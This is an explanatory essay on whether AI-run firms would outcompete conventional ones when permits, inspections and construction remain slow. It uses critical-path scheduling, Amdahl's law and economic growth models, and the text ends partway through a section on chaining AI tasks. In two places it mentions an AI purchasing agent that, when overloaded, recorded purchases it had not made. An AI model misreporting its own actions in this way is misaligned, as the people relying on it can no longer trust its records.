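# Do AI-driven firms gain a decisive advantage when permits, inspections and construction still take time?

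## What the question asks and how to measure an advantage

An AI-driven firm is one where AI systems do most of the office work, with few or no people in those roles. Office work here means tasks that need only information, such as design, drafting, scheduling, bidding, purchasing and accounts. In a conventional firm, people do most of that work, with or without AI tools. Some consultants and start-up founders expect AI-driven firms to take whole markets from conventional ones. In many industries, projects also include slow steps whose length the firm does not fully control, such as permits, inspections, deliveries, construction and clinical trials. An AI system can draft a building plan overnight, but the plan then waits in the same queue at city hall as everyone else's. The dispute is over how large an advantage AI-driven firms keep despite these waits, and whether it lies in speed, cost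 or volume.

A small apartment building is a good test case because office work and slow steps alternate throughout the project. The steps below follow the order in two handbooks for developers from the City of Sacramento, California, *Step-by-Step Guide to Planning Your Housing Project* and *Step-by-Step Guide to Construct Your Housing Project*. Both start after the developer has picked a site. A project timeline on file with the Oregon Legislature adds buying the land and finding funding, at three months to a year each.

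| Step | Kind |
|---|---|
| Find a site; check its zoning, size, height limits and design rules | Office work |
| Buy the land and raise the money | Office work to prepare the offer and the loan application; slow step while seller and lender decide |
| Prepare the planning application | Office work |
| City planner reviews it and the city decides | Slow step |
| City assigns a street address | Slow step |
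| Draw the full construction documents | Office work |
| City departments and outside agencies review the plans | Slow step, with office work whenever corrections come back |
| Pay fees, hire a contractor, order materials | Office work |
| Wait for deliveries | Slow step |
| Build, with inspections of the ground works, foundation, framing and insulation | Slow step |
| Final inspections and permission to move in | Slow step |

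Plan review is the most mixed of these because it alternates between officials and the applicant. Officials list corrections, the applicant revises the drawings and resubmits them, and the officials check them again. Each round is called a review cycle. Sacramento tells applicants that the length of the review depends partly on how quickly they respond. The industry flowchart in Build Florida 2030's *How an apartment community is Developed in Florida* (2025) shows three rounds for the site plans and three more for the construction plans, with up to 60 days between permit reviews. The whole project takes more than four years.

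### How far real firms have gone

The two definitions mark the ends of a range, and most companies fall between them. The extreme case would be a firm with no human employees, which Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues called an AI-only firm in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, a Boston Consulting Group article. They wrote in October 2025 that no true example existed yet. For industries such as construction, they expected hybrids, in which AI agents decide and coordinate while people or robots do the physical work. They also expected human founders to keep signing contracts, because no country recognises an AI system as a legal person.

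Their statement appears to hold a year later, though by a smaller margin. In November 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced that its system, Steve, was running three digital businesses it had bought. The company says a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had grown 127.7% at one business but was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. These figures can't establish the value of AI management because they cover only three businesses and there is nothing to compare them with.

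Andon Labs, which began with an AI-operated vending machine, has gone further by running shops and cafés with no human decision-makers, according to its co-founder, Lukas Petersson (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The company employs two full-time workers at its San Francisco store, so the store is not an AI-only firm, but it fits the looser definition of an AI-driven one, which is the relevant definition for anyone doing construction. Petersson added that AI does better in simpler operations, and that the café and the store are messier than the vending machine because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

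Other firms are AI-driven in only some departments. The Elysian's *The $10 Million Company With One Employee* describes Last Accounting Company, a four-person firm where AI agents do much of the bookkeeping and tax work under a certified accountant. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the codebase at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while people still choose the research direction and make the major go/no-go decisions.

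### The critical path

Faster office work shortens a project only if somebody was waiting for it. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gives a method for checking this. It represents a project as a network of jobs, each of which can start only after the jobs it depends on have finished. Deliveries count as jobs, so the network includes time spent waiting. For each job, Kelley and Walker calculated the earliest time it can start and the latest time it can finish without delaying the project. A job that needs all the time between the two is critical. If a job needs less, the difference is its float, which is how far it can slip without delaying the project. The critical jobs form an unbroken chain from start to finish, called the critical path. It is the longest sequence of jobs that must follow one another, and it determines how long the project takes.

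In Sacramento, a developer must have a street address before applying for a building permit, and a new address can take up to four weeks. Suppose the developer requests the address on the day the planning approval arrives, the address takes the full four weeks, and the construction documents take ten. The address then has six weeks of float, so issuing it sooner would not bring the building forward. If an AI system draws the documents in one week instead, drafting is nine weeks shorter, but the developer can apply for the permit only six weeks sooner because the address is now on the critical path.

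Kelley and Walker tried their method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant for DuPont. Only about 10% of the jobs and seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, meaning that a delay to any of them would delay the whole project. They calculated that the project could finish two months ahead of the authorised schedule at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% rise in direct costs, provided the money went to the critical jobs. So if an AI-driven firm does all of its office work ten times faster, most of the speedup will go to jobs that could have run late without delaying the project. But the case also suggests a way for such a firm to gain, because DuPont's ordinary scheduling group had left three of the seven critical deliveries off its list. Scheduling is office work, and a firm that does it better can order the right items earlier and wait less, even if no supplier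 works any faster.

### Amdahl's law

The formula for the gain comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers almost arbitrarily fast. About 40% of the instructions in real programs, he estimated, were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so parallel processing could raise the total speed by five to seven times at most. His paper contained no equations; the version now in use, which Saylor Academy gives in its teaching material, is

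S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, s is the speed-up of that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole, meaning the old duration divided by the new one. If the old duration is 1, the affected part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, p/s approaches 0 and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it cannot exceed however large the improvement.

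If office work takes up 20% of the time on a building's critical path, removing it entirely gives a speed-up of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a 30-month project takes 24 months. Doing the office work twice as fast gives a speed-up of 1.11, and doing it ten times as fast gives 1.22, so further improvements in AI can add at most 0.03. The blogger evnm gives a cooking example in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*. If someone chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45, buying them ready-cut reduces preparation to one minute, but dinner is ready only 23% sooner.

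The same formula explains why forecasts from all-digital industries predict much larger gains. Lukic and colleagues mention insurers that report cutting claims processing time more than 50-fold. A gain of that size is possible only if software could take over work that made up at least 98% of the original time. That may well be true of settling a simple claim, but it is not true of putting up an apartment building. Determining the actual share for a building requires measured building times.

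Amdahl's law also implies increasing returns for a firm that can automate nearly everything. If a process has ten steps of a month each, removing one makes it 1.11 times as fast, but removing one when only two remain doubles its speed. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this pushes AI companies to automate their remaining human steps, and they cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. An AI-driven firm avoids such delays, while a conventional firm with excellent AI tools still waits for its own managers to read, approve and reply. On a building project the increasing returns stop early, because even a firm with no human managers must wait for the permit and for the concrete to cure.

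The share p in the formula must be a share of the time on the critical path. Office work may account for a third of a developer's payroll but a far smaller part of its calendar. The formula also holds the remaining 1 − p fixed, although better office work may change it. If a cleaner set of drawings passed in one review cycle where a conventional firm needs three, two gaps between reviews would disappear. At Florida's upper figure of 60 days each, that would save four months of waiting on others. If AI does produce applications with fewer errors, an estimate of the advantage that holds every slow step fixed will therefore be too low.

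### Duration, cost and throughput

A firm can be ahead of its rivals in duration, throughput or cost. Duration is how long one project takes, throughput is how many projects the firm finishes in a year, and cost is how much it spends on each project. These advantages are separate, so a firm can have lower costs and higher throughput even if each of its projects takes as long as its rivals' do.

In this example, two developers each take 24 months to complete a building. Permits, inspections and construction take up all 24 months, and the developers do all their office work while they wait. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

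| | Conventional firm | AI-driven firm |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of one building | 24 months | 24 months |
| Office cost per building | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| Total cost per building | $5,000,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Buildings finished per year | 4 | 12 |
| Buildings under way at any time | 8 | 24 |

The AI-driven firm has a speed-up of exactly 1, yet it produces three times as much as its rival because its office can manage 24 projects at once and 24 permit applications can wait in the queue at the same time. Amdahl's limit applies to a single job of fixed size. In a comment published with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel made the related point that when a computing problem grows along with the machine, the sequential part becomes negligible and large numbers of processors become useful.

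The same arithmetic applies to cost. Cutting the AI-driven firm's office bill by five-sixths makes the building only 4% cheaper, because land, materials and site labour make up nearly all of the cost. Lukic and colleagues compare an AI coding agent at $9 an hour with human programmers at $30 to $75, a gap that matters a lot in a business that sells code. In construction, a gap like that would mainly raise the developer's margin. A developer that earned 10% on each sale would earn almost 14% at the same selling price, or could slightly underbid its rival.

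The tripled output is the most impressive figure in the table but also the least certain. Having 24 buildings under way takes three times as many sites, loans and crews as having eight. If any of these is scarce, it becomes a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however much the firm does of the others. The office itself also may not scale as smoothly as the example assumes. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs purchasing agent at the same time, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Petersson said this happened because the agent does a single task very well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

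### When an advantage is decisive

An advantage is decisive if it is large and lasting enough that conventional rivals lose most of the market, whether to one AI-driven firm or to many, and cannot recover it. A firm can grow a lot without meeting this standard. In a city that completes 100 apartment buildings a year, the firm in the table has grown from a conventional developer's 4% share to 12%, which makes it a successful business but leaves most of the market with its rivals.

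Slow steps that every firm must go through reduce an AI-driven firm's proportional speed-up but not its lead in months, so they do not by themselves settle whether its advantage is decisive. Suppose the slow steps take F months for every firm, and office work adds C months to the critical path at the conventional firm and A months at the AI-driven one. The speed-up is (F + C)/(F + A), which shrinks towards 1 as F grows. The lead is (F + C) − (F + A) = C − A months, which does not depend on F. For example, if office work adds six months at the conventional firm and none at the AI-driven one, and the slow steps take 24 months, the speed-up is 1.25 and the lead is six months. If the slow steps took ten years, the speed-up would fall to 1.05, but the lead would still be six months.

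The value of a six-month lead depends on the market. If a city has one site to award, or a large tenant will sign with whoever can open first, the earlier firm wins the site or the tenant outright, and a one-week lead would be enough. If renters choose among whatever flats are empty in the month they move, the earlier firm collects six months of extra rent and then competes on price and location like its neighbours. Even a twentyfold speed-up would not be decisive if rivals could buy the same software the following spring. The two-year wait that both firms face also gives a conventional firm time to copy its competitor's methods before the first building opens, though any building it then starts will take another two years.

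## The case that AI-driven firms pull decisively ahead

The case for a decisive advantage depends more on growth than on finishing each project sooner. Its supporters think a firm made of software could expand faster than any company made of people, and that slow permits, inspections and construction would do little to stop it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest version of this argument, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two founders of Mechanize. Patel has invested in the start-up, which aims to automate all work.

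Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes AI systems that can do almost anything a human worker can. Given that assumption, he is 25% sure that his account roughly describes how firms made up of such systems would work. His confidence that firms like the ones he describes will appear must therefore be lower.

### Copying workers, teams and whole firms

A company that wants another excellent engineer today has to find, hire and train one. An AI worker is software, so a firm could copy it along with its skills and judgment, and pay only for the computing that the copy uses. The firm could also spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, which would justify far more training than any person gets. A developer might have an AI permit specialist that knew the building code of every city in the country. Patel adds that a firm could copy a small team that works well together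 and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

Management often limits how far a firm can expand, and Patel thinks AI would remove this limit too. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on summaries and dashboards. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the firm had chips for, and a central system would absorb what each copy learned. If one copy learned that a city's fire department wanted a wider access lane, the firm could correct its plans for every other project there the same day. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central system alone, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.

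The same reasoning applies to the firm as a whole. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies haven't multiplied until they fill the economy because they are made of people and can't be duplicated. Firms vary and markets select among them, but firms don't reproduce accurately. An AI-driven firm could open an exact copy of itself in another city, keep the changes that made money and drop the rest. Patel therefore expects firms to become much larger, but he doesn't predict that one of them will absorb the economy. He argues that a firm's internal plans need profits and losses as an outside check, and that a company that grows too large may lose touch with its market.

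Evidence supports only the start of this argument. Companies already run many identical copies of one model, but nobody has yet copied a proven management team or merged what thousands of agents learned on the job into one chief executive. The Andon Labs purchasing agent lost track of orders from 25 journalists, a small example of why handling more work takes more than computing power.

### Lower costs and faster decisions

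Lukic and colleagues make a more commercial case. They imagine an insurer facing a new rival that has no employees, charges 50% less and settles claims in minutes. Such a firm would save on benefits, office leases and personnel departments as well as wages. Its main cost would be computing, and they estimate that the price of using AI models falls about tenfold a year, while wages usually rise. The firm could answer customers at any hour and set its strategy weekly instead of annually. When its chief executive changed course, every AI agent would follow at once, without the resistance that employees can put up to a reorganisation.

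How far prices could fall depends on what customers are paying for. Apart from claims, an insurer's costs are mostly office work. Most of a developer's costs are for other things, so even free office work could not halve the price of an apartment building. Faster decisions might matter more to a developer, who could reprice unsold flats every morning or drop a site the day interest rates moved. Lukic and colleagues offer no measurements from a firm that has made such gains.

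Boston Consulting Group also sells advice on the subject, and much of the article tells executives how to prepare. Even so, Lukic and colleagues expect firms without employees to appear first in software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. In other industries, they see an opportunity for established companies to do the manufacturing and delivery while AI-only firms handle design and sales. That division would leave conventional firms with a large part of the business, so their rivals' advantage would fall well short of decisive.

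### Working around the slow steps

None of these advantages makes a permit arrive sooner. The best-known account of what very capable AI could do about such limits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He argues that they would not transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own pace, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and the law requires clinical trials. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and he thinks extra intelligence will often be just as useless at first. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around most of these limits, but never around physical laws.

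Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments must follow others. He is writing about science and society and doesn't discuss one firm beating another, but his argument suggests several things a firm could do about its slow steps.

The simplest way to work around these delays is to run more projects at once. In his account, each experiment has a delay that nobody can remove, but "massive parallelism" may still be possible. Even if a drug takes a year to get through trials, progress can be fast when hundreds go through at the same time.

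A larger version of the earlier example of two developers, using invented figures, shows what such growth would require. Suppose both firms now take three years over each building, one for design and permits and two for construction, but the AI-driven firm's office can manage ten times as many projects. Each building costs $5 million, of which the developer pays $1 million for the land at the start and the rest evenly over the two years of construction. Each site employs 25 workers.

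| | Conventional firm | AI-driven firm |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of one building | 3 years | 3 years |
| Buildings under way at any time | 6 | 60 |
| Buildings finished per year | 2 | 20 |
| Sites to buy per year | 2 | 20 |
| Buildings under construction at any time | 4 | 40 |
| Workers on site | 100 | 1,000 |
| Money tied up | $14 million | $140 million |

A firm with 60 projects under way, each lasting three years, finishes 20 a year. It has $60 million tied up in land, at $1 million per project. Two-thirds of the projects are under construction, and the firm has spent an average of $2 million on each of those 40, half the construction budget, which adds $80 million. The total is $140 million, and a firm that starts from nothing must find all of it before it sells its first building.

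In a city that completes 100 apartment buildings a year, this firm would have a fifth of the market. But the city has sites and crews for only about 100 buildings, so the AI-driven firm would have to outbid its rivals for most of its extra land and workers. The permit office might also fall behind if applications multiplied.

Because firms must outbid rivals for sites, a small cost advantage is more valuable than it looks. In the earlier example, the AI-driven firm saved $200,000 a building on office work, so it could offer $1.2 million for a site worth $1 million to its rival and still spend no more in total than the rival would. If landowners always took the highest bid, a 4% saving on each building could win the firm most of the sites in the city. A conventional firm could match the offer only by accepting a lower profit or by cutting its own office costs with the same software. This is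 probably the most plausible route to a decisive advantage in construction, and it works through cost and volume without either firm building faster. The arithmetic holds for any firm with such a saving, but the claims that one AI-run office could manage 60 buildings and that lenders would trust it with $140 million are extrapolation.

A firm could also use the waiting time to prepare. Patel imagines an AI chief executive that simulates a regulator's response to a takeover and compares a thousand strategies in five minutes. Similarly, during plan review, a developer could draw the revision for each correction the city might request, then send the right one within an hour of the request. Five yes-or-no questions that affect one another produce 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of drawings, and an AI system might prepare them all where a human office would draw one. With 20 such questions there are more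 than a million sets, so the firm would have to guess which were likely. Preparation also shortens only the applicant's part of each review cycle. If an architect normally takes three weeks to answer each of three rounds of corrections, the developer can save at most nine weeks.

Some slow steps take less time in some jurisdictions than in others. Amodei mentions helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, Erdil expected regulation to be the main obstacle to rapid growth from AI, and growth to differ between jurisdictions as a result. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, predicts that if one US state bans robots, the building boom will move to neighboring states and the permissive states will collect the profits.

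A firm can move a robot factory because buyers elsewhere can use its products, but an apartment building in Texas can't house someone who works in Sacramento. Erdil named housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight as fields where heavy regulation has lasted, but argued that governments would treat AI differently because they would lose far more by blocking it. That may be true of AI as a whole, but a city gains about as much from an apartment building designed by AI as from any other, so its officials have no new reason to approve it faster. Erdil also called regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth, and said it would be reasonable to put a 10% to 20% chance on worldwide rules preventing it.

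### Directing people and changing the slow step

Construction takes time partly because crews wait for instructions, materials and one another, and better direction could reduce those waits. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation labels a rough research note, treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of a much larger change. AI systems would advise workers in real time through phones with cameras and microphones, and adjust the whole plan as jobs ran late. The estimated gain is twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. These multiply to 12, which the note rounds to about ten. A summary of the note suggests this could happen within a few years.

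The first two factors are based on measured differences in productivity. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. It is an assumption that AI direction would bring ordinary crews up to the level of the best. The two factors may also overlap, because top firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers. The third factor gives an AI-driven firm no advantage over its rivals, because people who leave office jobs can join any firm's crew. That leaves a single firm with at most a sixfold gain in output per worker, only some of which would shorten the project.

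The most direct evidence on AI managers comes from the shops run by Andon Labs. The company gave an AI agent called Luna a leased store in San Francisco and $100,000. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that Luna found contractors and painters, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. Luna also made such a mess of the staff schedule that the store had to close for three days. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using the country menu on a contractor website.

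Mona, the agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of more than $21,000 and taken about $5,700 in sales, according to Associated Press figures in The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these mistakes don't show the limit of what AI managers can do. The experiments show that an AI system can recruit people and give them physical work to do, but there is no sign yet that it manages them better than a competent person would, which the tenfold estimate requires.

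A more ambitious approach is to aim research at the slowest step. Amodei suggests that AI could develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, and cell models good enough that drugs need fewer rounds of human trials. He also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. In a simple comparison of two groups, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. His main example is the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been enough.

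The vaccines are good evidence that a slow step can shrink when a treatment works well and the authorities want it urgently. They are weaker evidence about ordinary drugs developed without that urgency. In construction, the equivalent might be a concrete that cures faster or a bathroom built whole in a factory. Such an invention would speed up every developer who could buy it, so it would put one firm decisively ahead only if that firm kept it to itself.

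### From human crews to robot factories

If AI systems learned to control robots as well as people control their own bodies, the supply of human labour would stop limiting construction. Robot factories could then build more robot factories, which Forethought calls an industrial explosion. Forethought estimates the pace in two ways. First, US manufacturing produces goods each year worth roughly half the physical capital it uses. At that rate the capital could double in about two years, and better control by AI might cut this to one. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. After adjusting for the cost of building new factories quickly and for cheaper AI labour, this estimate also comes to about a year. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

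Binder gets a similar result from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He assumes that machines can do all the work but that no other technology improves, and finds that physical output could double roughly every year. In his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he tests the objection that factories take time to build. With plants running around the clock and no delays, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in 0.88 years. If there is an average wait of two years between paying for a structure and using it, the rate falls to 0.49 and doubling takes 1.4 years. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a two-year wait corresponds to projects that take four years, far longer than the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory.

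On these assumptions, long construction times slow growth but don't stop it. A permit that takes a year might do even less harm, since a firm can apply before spending much money. The calculation doesn't cover the possibility that a permit is refused.

Binder also argues that output could grow greatly even if a few tasks can't be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. This assumes that people can retrain and that adding workers speeds up the remaining task. More electricians could wire more buildings, for example, but each building would still have to wait for its inspection.

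Apartment developers, AI-driven or conventional, would at first pay more for their crews. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, while investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. The scenario also depends on AI that can do any job a person can. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that, even though they had begun to prove open problems in mathematics and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The person who posted Forethought's podcast interview with him commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

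Growth this fast would make a short head start much more valuable. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production. A lead of L years with a doubling time of T years makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as large. A six-month lead would make a firm 1.4 times the size of its rival if both doubled every year, but only 1.5% larger if both grew by 3% a year. The ratio stays the same as long as both firms grow at the same rate. To pull further ahead, the leader would need AI or robots that its rivals could not get. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs doubt that it could rely on this. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, they write that whatever a solo founder can build with many AI workers is likely to face competition from others using the same nearly free AI.

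## The case that slow steps cap the advantage

Many economists expect far less from AI than Patel or Binder does, because they think the tasks AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap largely to different views of these weak links. For a developer that uses AI for its desk work, the weak link could be the permit office or a shortage of building sites or electricians.

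### Why unlimited office work leaves output limited

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model of the US economy. The two Stanford economists combine the amounts of many tasks into total output with this formula:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the first two tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes every task essential.

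If σ is 1/2, both exponents equal −1, and the formula for two tasks simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. Suppose a city's developers need only office work and site work, and start with 20 units of each.

| Office work | Site work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 |

A hundredfold increase in office work almost doubles output, and even unlimited office work would achieve no more than doubling both tasks. Output is limited in the same way with any number of tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and an infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero, so an unlimited task adds nothing to the sum. If every task but one is unlimited, total output equals the amount of the remaining task.

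How much the slowest step limits output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) gives an example with an elasticity of exactly one between cognitive and physical tasks, where a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output tenfold and output has no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on the history of computers and on studies of how easily machines replace labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on it. These elasticities are averages for the whole economy, and the elasticity between drawings and a building permit is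 practically zero, because no number of drawings makes up for a missing permit.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if machines do a whole group of tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 1/2 the factor is 1/0.98, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, the figure that Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave in a talk. With σ at 0.3 the gain is less than 1%. (At 1/2 the formula matches the limit in Amdahl's law, with a share of costs in place of a share of time.)

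The 2% covers only the work that software already does, whereas an AI-driven firm uses software for work that people do today. A fairer test would make all cognitive labour unlimited. Jones and Tonetti put that labour at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, making it unlimited raises output by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published essay. For the conventional developer in the earlier example, office work is 4.8% of the cost of a building, so unlimited office work would produce only 2% to 5% more building from the same land, materials and crews.

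### How slowly growth speeds up

Slow steps limit the advantage less if machines take over more of the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. Switching brings no gain at first, because both cost the same at that moment, but the gain grows as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate this difference in rates of improvement at no less than 3.6 percentage points a year across US private business since 1950 and 9.5 points in the computer industry since 1987.

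These estimates depend heavily on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated by each decade. If the true pace was half their estimate, the minimum difference for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research produces better machines. If AI continues the pattern of private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The equations then give infinite income around 2060, which is where the model stops being usable. This explosion requires machines to eventually do every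 essential task. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They call the numbers preliminary, and Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth in the fast case reaching 13% by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people must always do 5% of the tasks, unlimited automation of the rest raises output 3.6-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. Binder's figure for the same share is larger, at twentyfold, mainly because he moves everyone else to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of human work on them unchanged. Their assumption is more realistic for permits, because a developer can't send its former draughtsmen to work in the city's plan-review office.

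Coey objects that, in this model, each new idea improves machines at every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia reach a compatible result in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where capital flows towards the tasks with the least data when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Coey's objection is good when the bottleneck is technical, such as concrete that cures slowly. It is weaker when the bottleneck is a legal process, because a developer can invent a faster way to check plans but only the city can adopt it.

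Coey would also add AI systems to the model as digital workers, whose number grows with investment instead of population. That could relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth. But in the equation he suggests, digital workers contribute to a task only in proportion to their productivity at it, so a million of them would add nothing to final inspections if the law required a human inspector. Coey doesn't calculate how much either change would matter, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

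The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks likely to need people for several decades. But the blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade, and AI to be more productive than people at any such task that growth requires by about 2030. The blogger argues that the remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and that the elasticity would no longer matter. That doesn't follow, because the elasticity describes how much any scarce input holds back the others, whether that input is electricians, electricity or permits. Robot crews would remove a large weak link in construction, but inspections might well become the next one.

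### Why automation pays in bundles

A weak link can also be a task that a firm does badly. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study production in which output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

If the qualities of tasks multiply, a firm that does each of five tasks at 90% of perfect quality gets a result that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, of perfect. Perfecting one task raises the result by seven points, to 66%. If the other four are already perfect, the same improvement raises it by ten points, from 90% to 100%. Automating one task well can therefore increase the gain from automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may need to automate several tasks together.

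That favours an AI-driven firm over a conventional one that adds tools one at a time. A related reason, from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021), is that relying on AI makes a firm's decisions vary more, which causes problems elsewhere in the organisation unless its parts can work independently.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms also have a reason to keep people, because when machines take over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest. A project manager who used to divide 40 hours a week among design, bidding, accounts and permits could spend all 40 on permits. A conventional firm with good AI tools might therefore handle the slow steps better than a firm with no employees to send to city hall.

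### What a permit does to a run of AI steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find another reason to automate neighbouring steps together, which is that people have less to check. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls an AI chain, each result can go straight into the next step and the person checks only the last one.

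The AI has to get every step in the chain right, so the probabilities of success multiply. If checking an attempt takes t hours and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected checking time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), because the AI tries again until an attempt passes. For example, if a developer has five steps of office work, AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and each check takes an hour, the expected checking time is about 1.3 hours.

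| Arrangement | Expected checking time |
|---|---|
| A person checks every step | 5.3 hours |
| One chain of five steps | 1.3 hours |
| A permit after the third step, so chains of three and two | 2.3 hours |

The unbroken chain saves three-quarters of the checking time, but only because the AI is reliable. If the AI got each step right only 60% of the time, checking every step would take 8.3 hours, while checking only at the end of the chain would take 12.9. Better AI may therefore change little until it is reliable enough to make long chains worthwhile, when a firm reorganises and its costs fall suddenly. The saving can justify giving AI a step that a person does better, because stopping for the person would add a check.

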